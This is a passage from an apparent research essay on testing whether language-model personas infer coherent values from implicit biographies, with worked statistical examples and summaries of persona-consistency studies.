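| | Proofs | Contracts | Quick facts | Advice | Poems | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's profile | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Assistant's profile | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Ruth minus Assistant | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
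| Neutral characters minus Assistant | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Ruth's remaining shift | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Ruth is 0.7 below the Assistant on poems, but the florist and the other neutral characters also moved away from poems, by 0.2 on average, so only 0.5 of her change is specific to her. On advice, she appears unchanged, but subtracting the neutral characters' average change shows that she moved less than they did.

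The last row equals Ruth's profile minus the average neutral profile, because the Assistant's profile cancels out. The key should therefore predict how Ruth differs from an ordinary person, and the raters need to know this when they fill it in. Both subtractions are still worth reporting because they show how much of the change any biography would have caused.

Psychologists use a similar correction when they measure how well one person knows another. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* points out that most people resemble the average person, so a judge can score well on a stranger by describing someone typical. The correction can be large. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, the overall agreement between mothers' descriptions of a person's personality and the person's own was 0.47, but it fell to 0.29 for the traits that set that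 person apart. For friends, it fell from 0.41 to 0.23.

### Why counting correct signs misleads

Suppose the raters had to choose up or down for Ruth on every topic, and they predicted that proofs, contracts and quick facts would rise and the other three would fall. The signs of her remaining shifts match all six predictions. If each sign were an independent coin toss, the probability of six matches would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, which seems like decent evidence.

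But the signs aren't independent, as coin tosses would be. Ruth's six shifts add up to zero because standardised scores measure each topic against the rest of the pool, so if contracts rise, something else has to fall. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, which *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* defines as summing to the same total for every individual. According to *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, the average correlation between k topics is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.2 for six topics. This makes an even split more likely than it would be with coins, so a key that predicts three rises and three falls is more likely to match by chance. If the scores are otherwise unrelated and normally distributed, the probability that such a key gets all six signs right is about 1 in 40.

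A more serious problem is that topics move together for reasons unrelated to Ruth's values. Proofs, contracts and quick facts all have checkable answers, while advice, poems and brainstorming mostly don't. Anything that pushed the model towards topics with checkable answers, such as a formal tone in the description, could therefore produce all six predicted signs. In the extreme case, the six signs are always either all right or all wrong, and the probability of a perfect result by chance is one half.

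### Matching each character to every key

A better test is to check whether Ruth's shifts fit her own key better than they fit the other characters' keys. This requires more characters, so the example adds three to Ruth and the original Dale. Nell is a hospice nurse who stays late to sit with patients. Gus travels with a fair and never takes the same road twice. Imran repairs lifts and takes broken radios home to find out what failed.

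The raters marked two topics up and two down for each character. The table shows the remaining shifts, with an arrow wherever the character's key contains a prediction.

| | Proofs | Contracts | Quick facts | Advice | Poems | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.4 ↑ | 0.6 ↑ | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 ↓ | −0.4 ↓ |
| Dale | −0.5 ↓ | −0.3 ↓ | 0.6 ↑ | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 ↑ |
| Nell | −0.3 ↓ | −0.1 | −0.2 ↓ | 0.7 ↑ | 0.1 ↑ | −0.2 |
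| Gus | −0.1 | −0.4 ↓ | −0.2 ↓ | −0.1 | 0.3 ↑ | 0.5 ↑ |
| Imran | 0.3 ↑ | −0.1 ↓ | 0.2 ↑ | −0.3 ↓ | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The match between a set of shifts and a key is the average shift on the two topics the key marks up, minus the average shift on the two it marks down. For Ruth's shifts and her own key, the match is 0.5 − (−0.45) = 0.95. For her shifts and Dale's key, which marks quick facts and brainstorming up and proofs and contracts down, it is −0.15 − 0.5 = −0.65. If the keys had different numbers of marks, a correlation between shifts and marks would be fairer.

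| | Ruth's key | Dale's key | Nell's key | Gus's key | Imran's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's shifts | 0.95 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| Dale's shifts | −0.55 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Nell's shifts | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.55 |
| Gus's shifts | −0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Imran's shifts | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.45 |

There are 120 ways to assign the five keys to the five characters, one each. The correct pairing has a total match of 3.55. The next best, which swaps Dale's key with Imran's, has 2.60. If the keys had nothing to do with the shifts, the correct pairing would have a 1 in 120 chance of scoring highest, so the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008, the smallest value the test can give with five characters.

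This test avoids the problems with counting signs because it keeps each character's shifts together. In all 120 pairings, the shifts still sum to zero and topics that move together still do so. The result also doesn't depend on the neutral characters, because a shift that all five characters share adds the same amount to every total, and subtracting it can't change how the pairings rank.

The number of characters limits the test more than the number of choices does. Four characters allow only 24 pairings, so the p-value can't go below 0.042, while six allow 720. Running Ruth again or rewording her description makes the estimate of her shifts more accurate but adds no pairings. The keys also have to differ, because if two characters had the same key, swapping them would change nothing and the lowest possible p-value would double.

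The result holds for the group but not necessarily for each character. Imran's match is less than half of Ruth's, and he might have failed if he had been compared with different characters. Descriptions that state the preferences outright would also pass easily, so a good result is evidence about implied preferences only if the descriptions passed the leak check. Even then, the model might have made one association per job, such as nurses with advice and adjusters with contracts, and the matching test can't distinguish five such associations from five sets of values.

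### Predicting a topic left out of the calculation

If a few values lie behind Ruth's shifts, her shifts on some topics should predict her shifts on others. The simplest model of this treats each shift as a sum of contributions from values:

s(c, t) = v₁(c) · l₁(t) + v₂(c) · l₂(t) + … + error

Here s(c, t) is the remaining shift of character c on topic t. The weight v₁(c) is how much more strongly character c holds the first value than an ordinary person does, and the loading l₁(t) is how strongly that value draws someone to topic t. The experimenter estimates Ruth's weights from all topics but one, predicts her shift on the omitted topic, and compares the prediction with the measured shift.

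Suppose raters judge how much each topic would appeal to someone who wants things to hold up. They give proofs and contracts a loading of 1, quick facts 0.5, advice −0.5, and poems and brainstorming −1. The experimenter hides Ruth's shift on poems and tries to predict it from the other five.

Ruth's six shifts sum to zero and the other five add up to 0.5, so anyone could work out that the hidden one is −0.5 without knowing anything about her. To remove this clue, the experimenter subtracts the average of the five visible shifts from each of them and does the same with the loadings. She then predicts how far poems lie from that average. The value weight that best fits the five visible topics is 0.44, and poems have a loading of −1.2 on this scale, so the prediction is −0.53. This is close to the measured figure of −0.60.

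One good prediction could be luck, so she repeats the procedure for every topic and every character, which gives thirty predictions in this example. To find out how accurate they would be by chance, she randomly reassigns the five characters' shifts within each topic, so that Ruth might get Gus's shift on poems and Nell's on contracts. She then recentres each shuffled profile so that it sums to zero and runs the procedure again. She does all of this a thousand times. Shuffling preserves how widely the shifts vary on each topic but breaks the connection between a character's shifts on different topics. If the real predictions have smaller errors than those from 95% of the shuffles, a character's shifts on some topics help predict its shifts on the others.

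Six topics give only five visible shifts, too few to estimate weights for more than one or two values. A dozen or more topics would be better, and the restriction that the shifts sum to zero also matters less as the number of topics grows. Raters can take candidate values from psychology. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen et al., 2024) uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. For example, independence and novelty are neighbours, and conformity is opposite them.

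The experimenter can also estimate the loadings from the other characters' shifts, without choosing any values in advance. Principal component analysis does this by finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation. When Gilg and colleagues applied it to 500 tasks under 16 persona conditions, including the Assistant, the first two patterns accounted for 52% of the variance, compared with less than 20% expected from unstructured noise. Personas on that model therefore differ from one another in fewer ways than they might. However, their prompts stated many preferences outright, and one of the patterns may mostly reflect the difference between the evil persona and all the others. Two strong patterns are a reason to try the held-out test, but they can't replace it, because they may not correspond to anything a person would value.

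Loadings from raters and loadings estimated from the data test slightly different things. If only the loadings from the data predict the hidden topics, the characters are coherent, but in a way the raters did not expect. These loadings must be estimated without the character whose hidden topic is being predicted, because otherwise her own shift would influence the prediction.

When the test fails, it helps to state the value directly in the prompt. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) uses prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". A matching prompt for Ruth might describe a person who cares above all that an account holds up, without mentioning any of the topics. If the model's choices across topics change as predicted under this prompt but not under Ruth's biography, the model failed to infer her values from her biography. If they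 don't change under either, it probably failed to apply the value to the tasks.

### Changing a single fact

A model with detailed stereotypes about occupations could pass both tests. If it holds that insurance people like paperwork and logic and have no use for poetry, it will get most of Ruth's key right without working out anything about Ruth. One way to rule this out is to keep the job and change a single fact in her life. One version of Ruth has this sentence:

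> In your second year you paid a claim on a forged survey, and a colleague lost his job over it.

The other has this one:

> In your second year you refused a claim over a missing signature, and a family lost their boat.

Both Ruths have the same age, job and habits, and both have something to regret, but the first has learned to check and the second to make allowances. Raters might predict that the first will like proofs and contracts more than the second, and advice less. If the model relied only on a stereotype about adjusters, the two Ruths' preferences would not differ. If their preferences differ in the predicted directions on several topics, the model has probably drawn a value from the episode.

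The topics furthest from the changed sentence provide the best evidence. Both versions of the sentence concern paperwork, so a difference on contracts alone could come from the words "forged survey". Neither mentions proofs, so a difference there is less likely to come from the wording. A third version, in which Ruth moves to an office overlooking the harbour in her second year, shows which of the two episodes made the difference. Gilg and colleagues also changed one sentence of a biography, but their sentences stated the preference outright.

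This design doesn't sharply separate stereotype from inference. "People who were once deceived become strict" is also a generalisation, and the model presumably learned it from the same novels and newspapers as the stereotypes. But it is about motives, applies to any occupation, and has consequences for many topics. A human reader would use roughly this kind of generalisation to work out Ruth's preferences.

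### Writing an unlikely person

Stereotypes work best on typical people, so another approach is to write a character whose traits rarely occur together:

> You are Carla Voss, 50. You repossess cars. You photograph every scratch before you tow. When the owner has no way home, you wait with them until somebody comes, and three times you have paid for the taxi.

Carla combines Ruth's insistence on checking with Nell's concern for people, in a job that suggests neither kindness nor patience. If the model works from values, her shifts should be roughly the sum of Ruth's and Nell's, which is 0.5 for both contracts and advice with the numbers above. If the model kept only the insistence on checking, her shift on advice would be near Ruth's −0.2. If it kept only the concern for people, her shift on contracts would be near Nell's −0.1. Simple addition is a rough assumption, and the shifts may well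 be smaller, so their direction matters more than their size.

The two traits should affect different topics as far as possible. A character with Ruth's carefulness and Gus's love of novelty would make a poor test, because the first trait raises the preference for contracts and lowers the preference for brainstorming, while the second does the reverse. These effects could cancel out, so any result near zero would fit the prediction. Raters should also confirm that the combination is rare. They may agree less on what such a person would like, which would leave fewer topics in the key.

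Two studies suggest that models will do worse here. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found them 9.7% less steerable towards personas with unusual combinations of traits. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, report that models given 26 attributes tend to keep only the most stereotyped ones. Kindness is the attribute of Carla's that a model is most likely to drop, because it fits her job least.

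The description has to include the unusual trait and leave out only its consequences. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of unlikely person, real survey respondents who give answers that are improbable given their backgrounds. Their example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the stability of the electricity grid. If her background doesn't mention the grid, the better guess is that she supports the phase-out, and a model that says so has reasoned soundly even though it is wrong about her. A model has to be told about such answers to get them right, so they can't test whether it infers preferences.

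### Shifts that are too loose or too tight

When Ruth's shifts don't agree across topics, the experimenter should first check whether they repeat. If her fondness for poems disappears in a second run, it was noise, and collecting more choices will help. If it comes back every time and the other topics still don't predict it, the model may have assembled her from unrelated associations, or she may just have a quirk, as people do. One stable exception among a dozen topics is no reason to call a character incoherent, but if most topics are exceptions, no set of values explains the shifts.

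A character can also be too coherent. Suppose Ruth's preference for every topic rose in exact proportion to how checkable its answers were. She would pass the held-out test with almost perfect predictions, but she would be a caricature who cares only about accuracy. A real adjuster might have other interests too, such as writing limericks for her niece.

Bang and colleagues found this kind of failure when they gave personas an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology and asked them questions from three American surveys. The personas' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among people. The prompts stated each persona's party, but the models relied on it for issues where party is a poor predictor of a real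 voter's views. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all of a persona's questions in one go. Some of its excess over people's figures may come from the model keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones, which testers can avoid by using a separate conversation for each choice.

Noise can hide the problem because it pulls correlations between topics towards zero. Suppose that, among people, two topics have a true correlation of 0.33 and each has a reliability of 0.9. The measured correlation is then 0.30. If the personas' true correlation is 0.60 but the reliability of each topic is only 0.5, their measured correlation is also 0.30. The personas match people on this measure, although their true correlation is almost twice as high and their answers are much less reliable. In Bang and colleagues' experiments, the usual ways of making personas more varied, such as raising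 the temperature or adding backstories, had this effect. On one model, they lowered the correlations, but the personas repeated their answers only 33–59% as reliably as people did over ten days.

The remedy is to compare personas with people at the same reliability. Bang and colleagues adjusted how sharply each persona favoured its likeliest answer until every method reached 0.9 of the human reliability, then compared the correlations. They also measured how much two halves of the human sample differed, since a simulation can't be expected to match people more closely than people match each other. An experimenter can do both with tasks, but she needs human choices between the same tasks and may have to collect them herself. Published results can sometimes be used instead. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) checks simulated answers to three questionnaires against the structure that earlier studies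 found among Lithuanian respondents.

Human data are also needed to judge how accurate the held-out predictions should be. If two values predicted a hidden topic with a correlation of 0.4 for people and 0.9 for personas (invented figures again), the personas would be too predictable.

### How many choices the tests need

If a character picks tasks from a topic with true probability p, the standard error of the measured rate after n independent trials is

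√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% range of about 43% to 57%. The difference between two characters' rates has a standard error of 0.05, so the experimenter can tell a shift from noise only if it reaches about ten percentage points. Detecting a five-point shift equally well requires 800 trials per topic for each character, because halving the error takes four times as many trials.

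This calculation assumes that the 200 answers are independent. Asking 20 pairs of tasks ten times each also gives 200 answers, but the ten answers to one pair resemble each other, and we learn more from them about that pair than about the topic. If answers to the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers are equivalent to only about 54 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.068. It is better to ask 200 different pairs once each.

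Each choice involves two tasks, so 600 pairs from different topics give each of the six topics 200 trials. Five characters, five neutral characters and the Assistant then require 6,600 choices, or 13,200 if every persona also has a reworded version. Answering that many one-letter questions takes a model little compute. Most of the effort is human, because each added character needs a description without leaks and several raters to fill in a key. But once each topic has a few hundred trials, a sixth character improves the matching test more than another ten thousand choices would.

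## What studies have found about agreement across topics

A model has to take two steps to conclude from Ruth Dorsey's receipts that she would like proofs. It has to infer from her life that she wants things to hold up, then work out what someone who wants that would choose. The closest studies mostly test only the second step, because they state a value, an opinion or a trait directly in the prompt. They also measure questionnaire answers, opinions or simulated actions rather than choices between tasks. They can still show whether a model given one fact about a character's mind changes its answers on other subjects to match.

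### From one value or opinion to the rest

Rozen and colleagues used a version of Schwartz's theory in which nineteen values form a circle with two main axes. One runs from conservation, which includes security and conformity, to openness to change. The other runs from self-enhancement, such as power and achievement, to self-transcendence, such as care for other people and nature. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly and the values across the circle lower, so someone who cares a great deal about dominating others is unlikely to care as much about benevolence. Psychologists have found this pattern in hundreds of samples around the world, so it is a useful standard for judging whether a persona's values fit together.

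Rozen and colleagues gave a 57-item questionnaire about these values to six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after those close to them, and the model rates how similar that person is to itself or its persona. Every model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. One prompt contained no persona, and the other four supplied either a title and surname, demographic details (age, gender, occupation and a hobby), a short persona that the model had written itself, or a single value such as "obeying all rules and laws".

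For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly every pair of values rose and fell together over the 300 runs. They drew the values as points on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together, and lined this map up with one based on answers from 53,472 people. The sum of the squared distances between matching points gives the misfit, which is 0 for a perfect match. These are the results at a temperature of 0 for the five models with complete data:

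| Model | No persona | Name | Demographics | Self-written persona | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Stating a value in the prompt gave the best match in all five models. When the prompt named one value, neighbouring values also received high scores, and scores fell towards the opposite side of the circle. The prompt did not specify the other eighteen values, so the models did more than follow the instruction. However, neighbouring values have similar descriptions, so a model that simply gave similar descriptions similar ratings would produce some of the same pattern.

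The other persona prompts are closer to an implicit description, and they mostly did worse. The personas that the models wrote themselves also included some stated values. Gemini Pro, for example, wrote about Emily, a young marketing manager devoted to her work and to the people close to her. This description already expresses achievement and benevolence before the model answers the questionnaire.

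A close match also doesn't show that the individual personas have much character. At a temperature of 0.7, names alone gave Gemma 2 9B a misfit of 0.12, almost as good as the 0.11 for stated values, although "Ms." and a surname imply very little about a person's values. Correlations ignore the size of differences, so three hundred nearly identical respondents can reproduce the human map if the small differences between them follow the human pattern.

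The average ranking of the values is even less informative about personas. Under many of the prompts, it correlated with the human ranking at above 0.8, but the Assistant's own values could account for much of that. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such studies, concludes that models have a "superficially coherent prosocial profile", ranking universalism, benevolence, conformity and security above power and achievement. People also tend to rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so a persona that kept the Assistant's values would look fairly human on this measure. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) extends the measurement to 625 combinations of circumstances, which is a better way to test whether a profile depends on the situation.

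In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) gave each persona an opinion instead of a value and compared the persona with a particular person. In 2018, 564 Americans had rated 64 statements on subjects ranging from talking to the dead to gun laws. A statistical analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups whose answers tend to go together. The researchers gave a model one respondent's demographics and opinion on the most typical statement in a group, then asked it for opinions on the group's other statements.

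For GPT-3.5, the average distance from the respondent's real answers on the six-point scale was 1.70 with demographics alone and 1.34 with the added opinion. With an opinion from a different group, it was 1.67. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with an unrelated opinion than with demographics alone (2.16 against 1.91) and better with a related one (1.60). Most of the improvement remained when the researchers added a reversed version of the same opinion with the opposite rating, so the models weren't just repeating the rating in the prompt.

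How much the opinion reduced error depended heavily on the subject. GPT-3.5's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 on beliefs about ghosts and similar topics, but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan issues such as gun control and unions. The other three models showed the same contrast less sharply. It is easy to guess that someone who talks to the dead also believes in souls leaving the body, whereas predicting someone's view of union protections from their view of gun laws requires some idea of their politics. There was also less error to remove on partisan issues.

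These models are now old. Newer ones seem to have the opposite problem with politics, since the personas in Bang and colleagues' 2026 experiments were overly partisan.

### From a trait to a decision

It is fairly easy to be consistent on a questionnaire because every item concerns the same kind of thing. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, measured decisions instead. They simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents, each a language model with its own role, discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The chair of the meeting then decided whether to operate. The case reports and risk assessments stayed the same in every run, and only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed.

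Each of the chair's personas came in two versions. One gave rules of conduct, such as ruling quickly or shifting the decision to the family. The other described only personality traits, and the researchers banned words such as "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay" from it. The avoidant chair, for example, is "anxious by temperament" and thinks first of who will be held responsible if a decision goes wrong. This comes close to an implicit description but, unlike Ruth's, it states the character's motives outright.

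| | No persona | Autocratic: rules | Autocratic: traits | Avoidant: rules | Avoidant: traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% | 2% | 15% |
| Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The trait descriptions didn't mention operations, but they still produced 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on the choice to operate now and 76% of the avoidant persona's. The anxious chair also ordered more tests, took longer to decide, and acted on more of the warning signs in the case reports, though with only 20 cases the last difference could be chance. A third persona, a consultative chair, had no clear effect on the choice to operate now in either version.

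These changes aren't independent, though they look like several effects of one trait. A chair who decides to investigate further before operating will order more tests, and another round of discussion also delays the decision. Most of the agreement could come from a single shift in how ready the chair is to commit.

Behaviours further from that decision mostly did not appear. According to its trait description, the autocratic chair tends to stop weighing evidence once it has formed a view. Yet it left 50.1% of warning signs unaddressed, against 50.0% without a persona, and all of its plans had a fallback. When given rules instead of traits, it left 71.8% unaddressed, and only 40% of its plans had a fallback. The avoidant chair was described as "drawn to spreading that weight across as many people as possible", but it involved the family in only 7.5% of runs, compared with 78% when given rules.

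Bai and colleagues point out that each missing behaviour would break a norm of clinical practice. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that safety training may suppress these behaviours. The avoidant chair might have overlooked the family because the prompt couldn't mention one, but it didn't turn to its colleagues more often either. It named 4.7 of them per ruling, compared with 5.2 without a persona. The trait results come from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so another model might leave out different behaviours.

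All of these decisions concern spine surgery. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested whether a persona behaves the same way when the story changes while the decisions stay the same. They built three investigation games, about a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company and a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game, the agent works through four stages and can read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played the games with ten personas, in 1,890 sessions.

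The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues argue that these differences weren't a sensible adaptation, because in two of the three models, agents that talked more in the medical game and agents that tested more in the mansion tended to be less successful.

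Personas can have consistent preferences even when the story has a large effect on what they do. Ruth, like every other character, would presumably talk more among sick people than among broken computers. But if she has a taste for documents, she should read more than other characters in the same story. Wang and colleagues' consistency index measures something like this. It subtracts each story's average behaviour, divides by the spread, and correlates what is left of a persona's behaviour across stories. A persona that differs from the others in the same way in every story scores 1.

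The most consistent persona, who prefers learning through conversation, had an average consistency score of 0.44 across the three models. The least consistent, who thinks in broad patterns, averaged −0.13. Randomly shuffled persona labels scored below 0.33 in 95% of cases, so most personas' consistency was indistinguishable from chance. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas was correct 31.9% of the time within a single story, but only 10.4% of the time when it was trained on one story and tested on another. Guessing would give 10%.

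Wang and colleagues think a persona carries over when its description contains "behavioural anchors", phrases that suggest a concrete action, as "conversation" suggests talking. The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in consistency. However, they identified anchors from the agents' behaviour, counting the features on which a persona differed from the average in the same direction in every story. The consistency index measures something close to this, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

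Rewriting the descriptions gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced "conversation" and "discussion" in the conversational persona with phrases like "dialogic sense-making", and its consistency on GPT-4o fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A second persona, who wants to examine every available resource once, fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. The 0.86 is puzzling because this persona ranked ninth of ten in the main experiment, but the drop is large.

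The new wording was more obscure and less concrete, so a plain sentence about enjoying company might have kept more of the effect. Even with the obscure wording, the character talked slightly more than average in all three stories.

Wang and colleagues recommend describing concrete actions when an agent needs to behave predictably. That would make Ruth's description explicit, but it doesn't guarantee consistency either. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions a particular type, its compliance varied by story, and in the mansion story an instruction to run tests had no measurable effect.

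The clinical results suggest that concrete actions aren't always necessary. Anxiety is directly relevant to whether to operate now or wait, whereas thinking in broad patterns gives hardly any reason to read rather than talk. A trait may therefore affect only the decisions it is relevant to, which would be reasonable for a person too.

### Traits the prompt left open

A model also fills in parts of a character that the description doesn't cover. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or political position. Each persona answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to questions in short and slightly longer conversations. The researchers ran every task five times, scored the surveys with the standard keys, and had GPT-4o judge which traits the other texts displayed.

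One study measured consistency as entropy, scaled so that 0 means a trait comes out the same way every time and 1 means that all the possibilities are equally common. For a trait with two sides, such as happy or sad, a 90–10 split gives 0.47. On Llama 3.3 70B, the average entropy was 0.07 for mood when the prompt specified a mood, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Political personas were less consistent partly because a question about favourite music gives them little chance to express political views. Among the personality traits, the models had the most trouble with unpleasant ones, such as being antagonistic or careless.

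Traits that the prompt left open could be just as stable. When the prompt specified only an occupation, the same model's entropy for mood was 0.05, slightly lower than when the prompt specified the mood. The model is cheerful, agreeable and conscientious by default, and it stayed that way when given an occupation, rather than inferring that pilots and nurses are happy people. A trait that stays the same across five kinds of task may therefore belong to the Assistant rather than to the character.

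Bai and colleagues found a similar problem with agreement across repeated decisions. Without a persona, three runs of the same case all agreed in 50% of cases, and with the rule-following autocratic chair they agreed in 85%. But that chair chose to operate in 93% of its runs, so three runs picked at random would all agree about 81% of the time. Its decisions were more uniform but not much more tailored to the individual patient.

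Some of the unassigned traits did depend on the persona. In Qwen-2.5 32B, which Reusens and colleagues used as their main example, sad characters seemed more introverted, less conscientious and less open than happy ones. Economically right-wing and socially authoritarian characters were less agreeable than their opposites. Characters in every occupation except economist were extroverted. It is unclear how accurate this is without comparable data on real economists. A learned association between jobs and personalities is the simpler explanation, since it is hard to think of a value that would make pilots outgoing and economists shy.

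Such associations do the most harm when a character doesn't fit them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried took sixty opinions on politics, race and gender from Pew Research Center surveys. They attributed each opinion to a member of the group that usually holds it, to a member of the opposite group (such as a liberal who supports more military spending), and to someone with no stated group. Seven models wrote statements in the voices of these people, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported.

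For political opinions, the statements supported the assigned side 92.5% of the time when the combination was typical, 75.9% when it was unusual, and 91.6% when the prompt named no group. The models could evidently express these opinions, but naming a group that doesn't typically hold them made the models less likely to do so. In some failures, they wrote the group's stereotypical view even though the prompt had stated the opposite. The gap between typical and unusual combinations was smaller for race (7.9 points) and gender (4.7 points).

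Mixed political views are common. In the Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and relatives of Llama 2, are several generations old, but Xiao and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that the tendency persists.

Researchers call an oversimplified portrayal of a group a caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed ways to measure caricature in 2023, and Liu, Diab and Fried adapted two of them. Individuation measures how reliably a classifier can tell a group member's statements from statements that express the same opinion with no group attached. Exaggeration measures where a statement's wording falls between wording typical of the group and wording typical of the opinion.

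Cheng and colleagues recommended describing people from more sides so that simulations are recognisable without being exaggerated. The unusual combinations seem to support this advice, because they scored lower on exaggeration (0.114 against 0.146) and slightly higher on individuation. But Liu, Diab and Fried scored only statements that expressed the assigned opinion, which excludes the worst caricatures, where the model had fallen back on the stereotype. Adding detail doesn't ensure that the model will follow it, though it may improve the portrayal when the model does.

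### Inferred values or a stereotype

Much of this evidence is consistent with two explanations. A model that expects a believer in ghosts to trust astrology may have inferred a general openness to the supernatural, or it may have learned that these beliefs tend to occur together. Comparing models with people doesn't show which explanation is right, because human survey answers reflect both shared motives and beliefs that people adopt together. A model could match Schwartz's circle or the nine groups of opinions perfectly under either explanation.

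Unusual combinations are more informative because the two readings predict different answers. If a model uses a liberal's support for military spending to infer her priorities, it should at least keep that opinion. If it falls back on the typical liberal, it will tend to drop it. Models dropped the stated opinion in about a quarter of the political statements with unusual combinations, compared with one in thirteen with typical ones. This shows that a group label can override even an explicit opinion, but not what the same models would do with a character who had no such label.

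The best evidence for values comes from prompts that don't name a social group. Rozen and colleagues told models only that a person valued obeying rules, without giving a job, party or age, and the models still adjusted other values roughly as people do. In the surgery department, every chair had the same job, so no stereotype about surgeons can explain why the anxious one waited.

A stereotype about anxious people could still explain the result, but the stereotypical timid boss surely passes the blame to others, and the anxious chair hardly ever did. However, a model that had fully worked out what such a person wants would also have shared the responsibility. A more likely explanation is that the model applied the trait only as far as its own standards of good medicine allowed. If so, it understood the character but did not fully adopt it, and asking the model what such a chair would do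 could confirm this.

The evidence that models infer a character's values from the character's life is much weaker. Names and demographic details imply too little to test this, the self-written personas include stated values, and the trait descriptions in the surgery department state the motive directly. That department would be a good place to test it with descriptions that only imply a value. One chair might have sold his house to the first buyer and regretted it, while another held out for a better offer and lost the sale. Both chairs have the same job, and neither fact concerns medicine. If the chair who sold too soon orders more tests and operates later than the one who waited too long, the model has probably applied a lesson from the house sale to medical decisions.

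## Checking other settings, long conversations and actions

Suppose Ruth Dorsey chooses contracts over poems far more often than the Assistant does, her changes agree across topics, and her description has passed the leak check. The experimenter then knows only what the model picks when it has just read about Ruth, sees two options and has to answer with a letter. Hardly anyone uses a persona that way. A simulated survey respondent may have to answer many questions in a row, and a shopping agent acts on its choices. Ruth's taste for contracts might disappear when she writes to a friend, fade over a long conversation, or have no effect on how she reads a contract. The experimenter can check all of this with the characters and tasks she already has.

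### Asking the same question in another setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how far a model's choices depend on what it is writing. They put the same paired questions to five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, in five settings. In one setting, the model saw only the question. In the others, it had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (word-pieces) before it chose. They collected more than 1.2 million choices in total.

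About half of these choices compared countries, for example on "vibes" or life expectancy. The choices differed significantly between two settings in 37% of comparisons, both overall and for Llama 3.3 70B alone. The researchers also tried two of the usual robustness checks on that model. Paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature produced them in 5%, about what chance would give. A ranking can therefore pass the usual checks and still depend on the setting.

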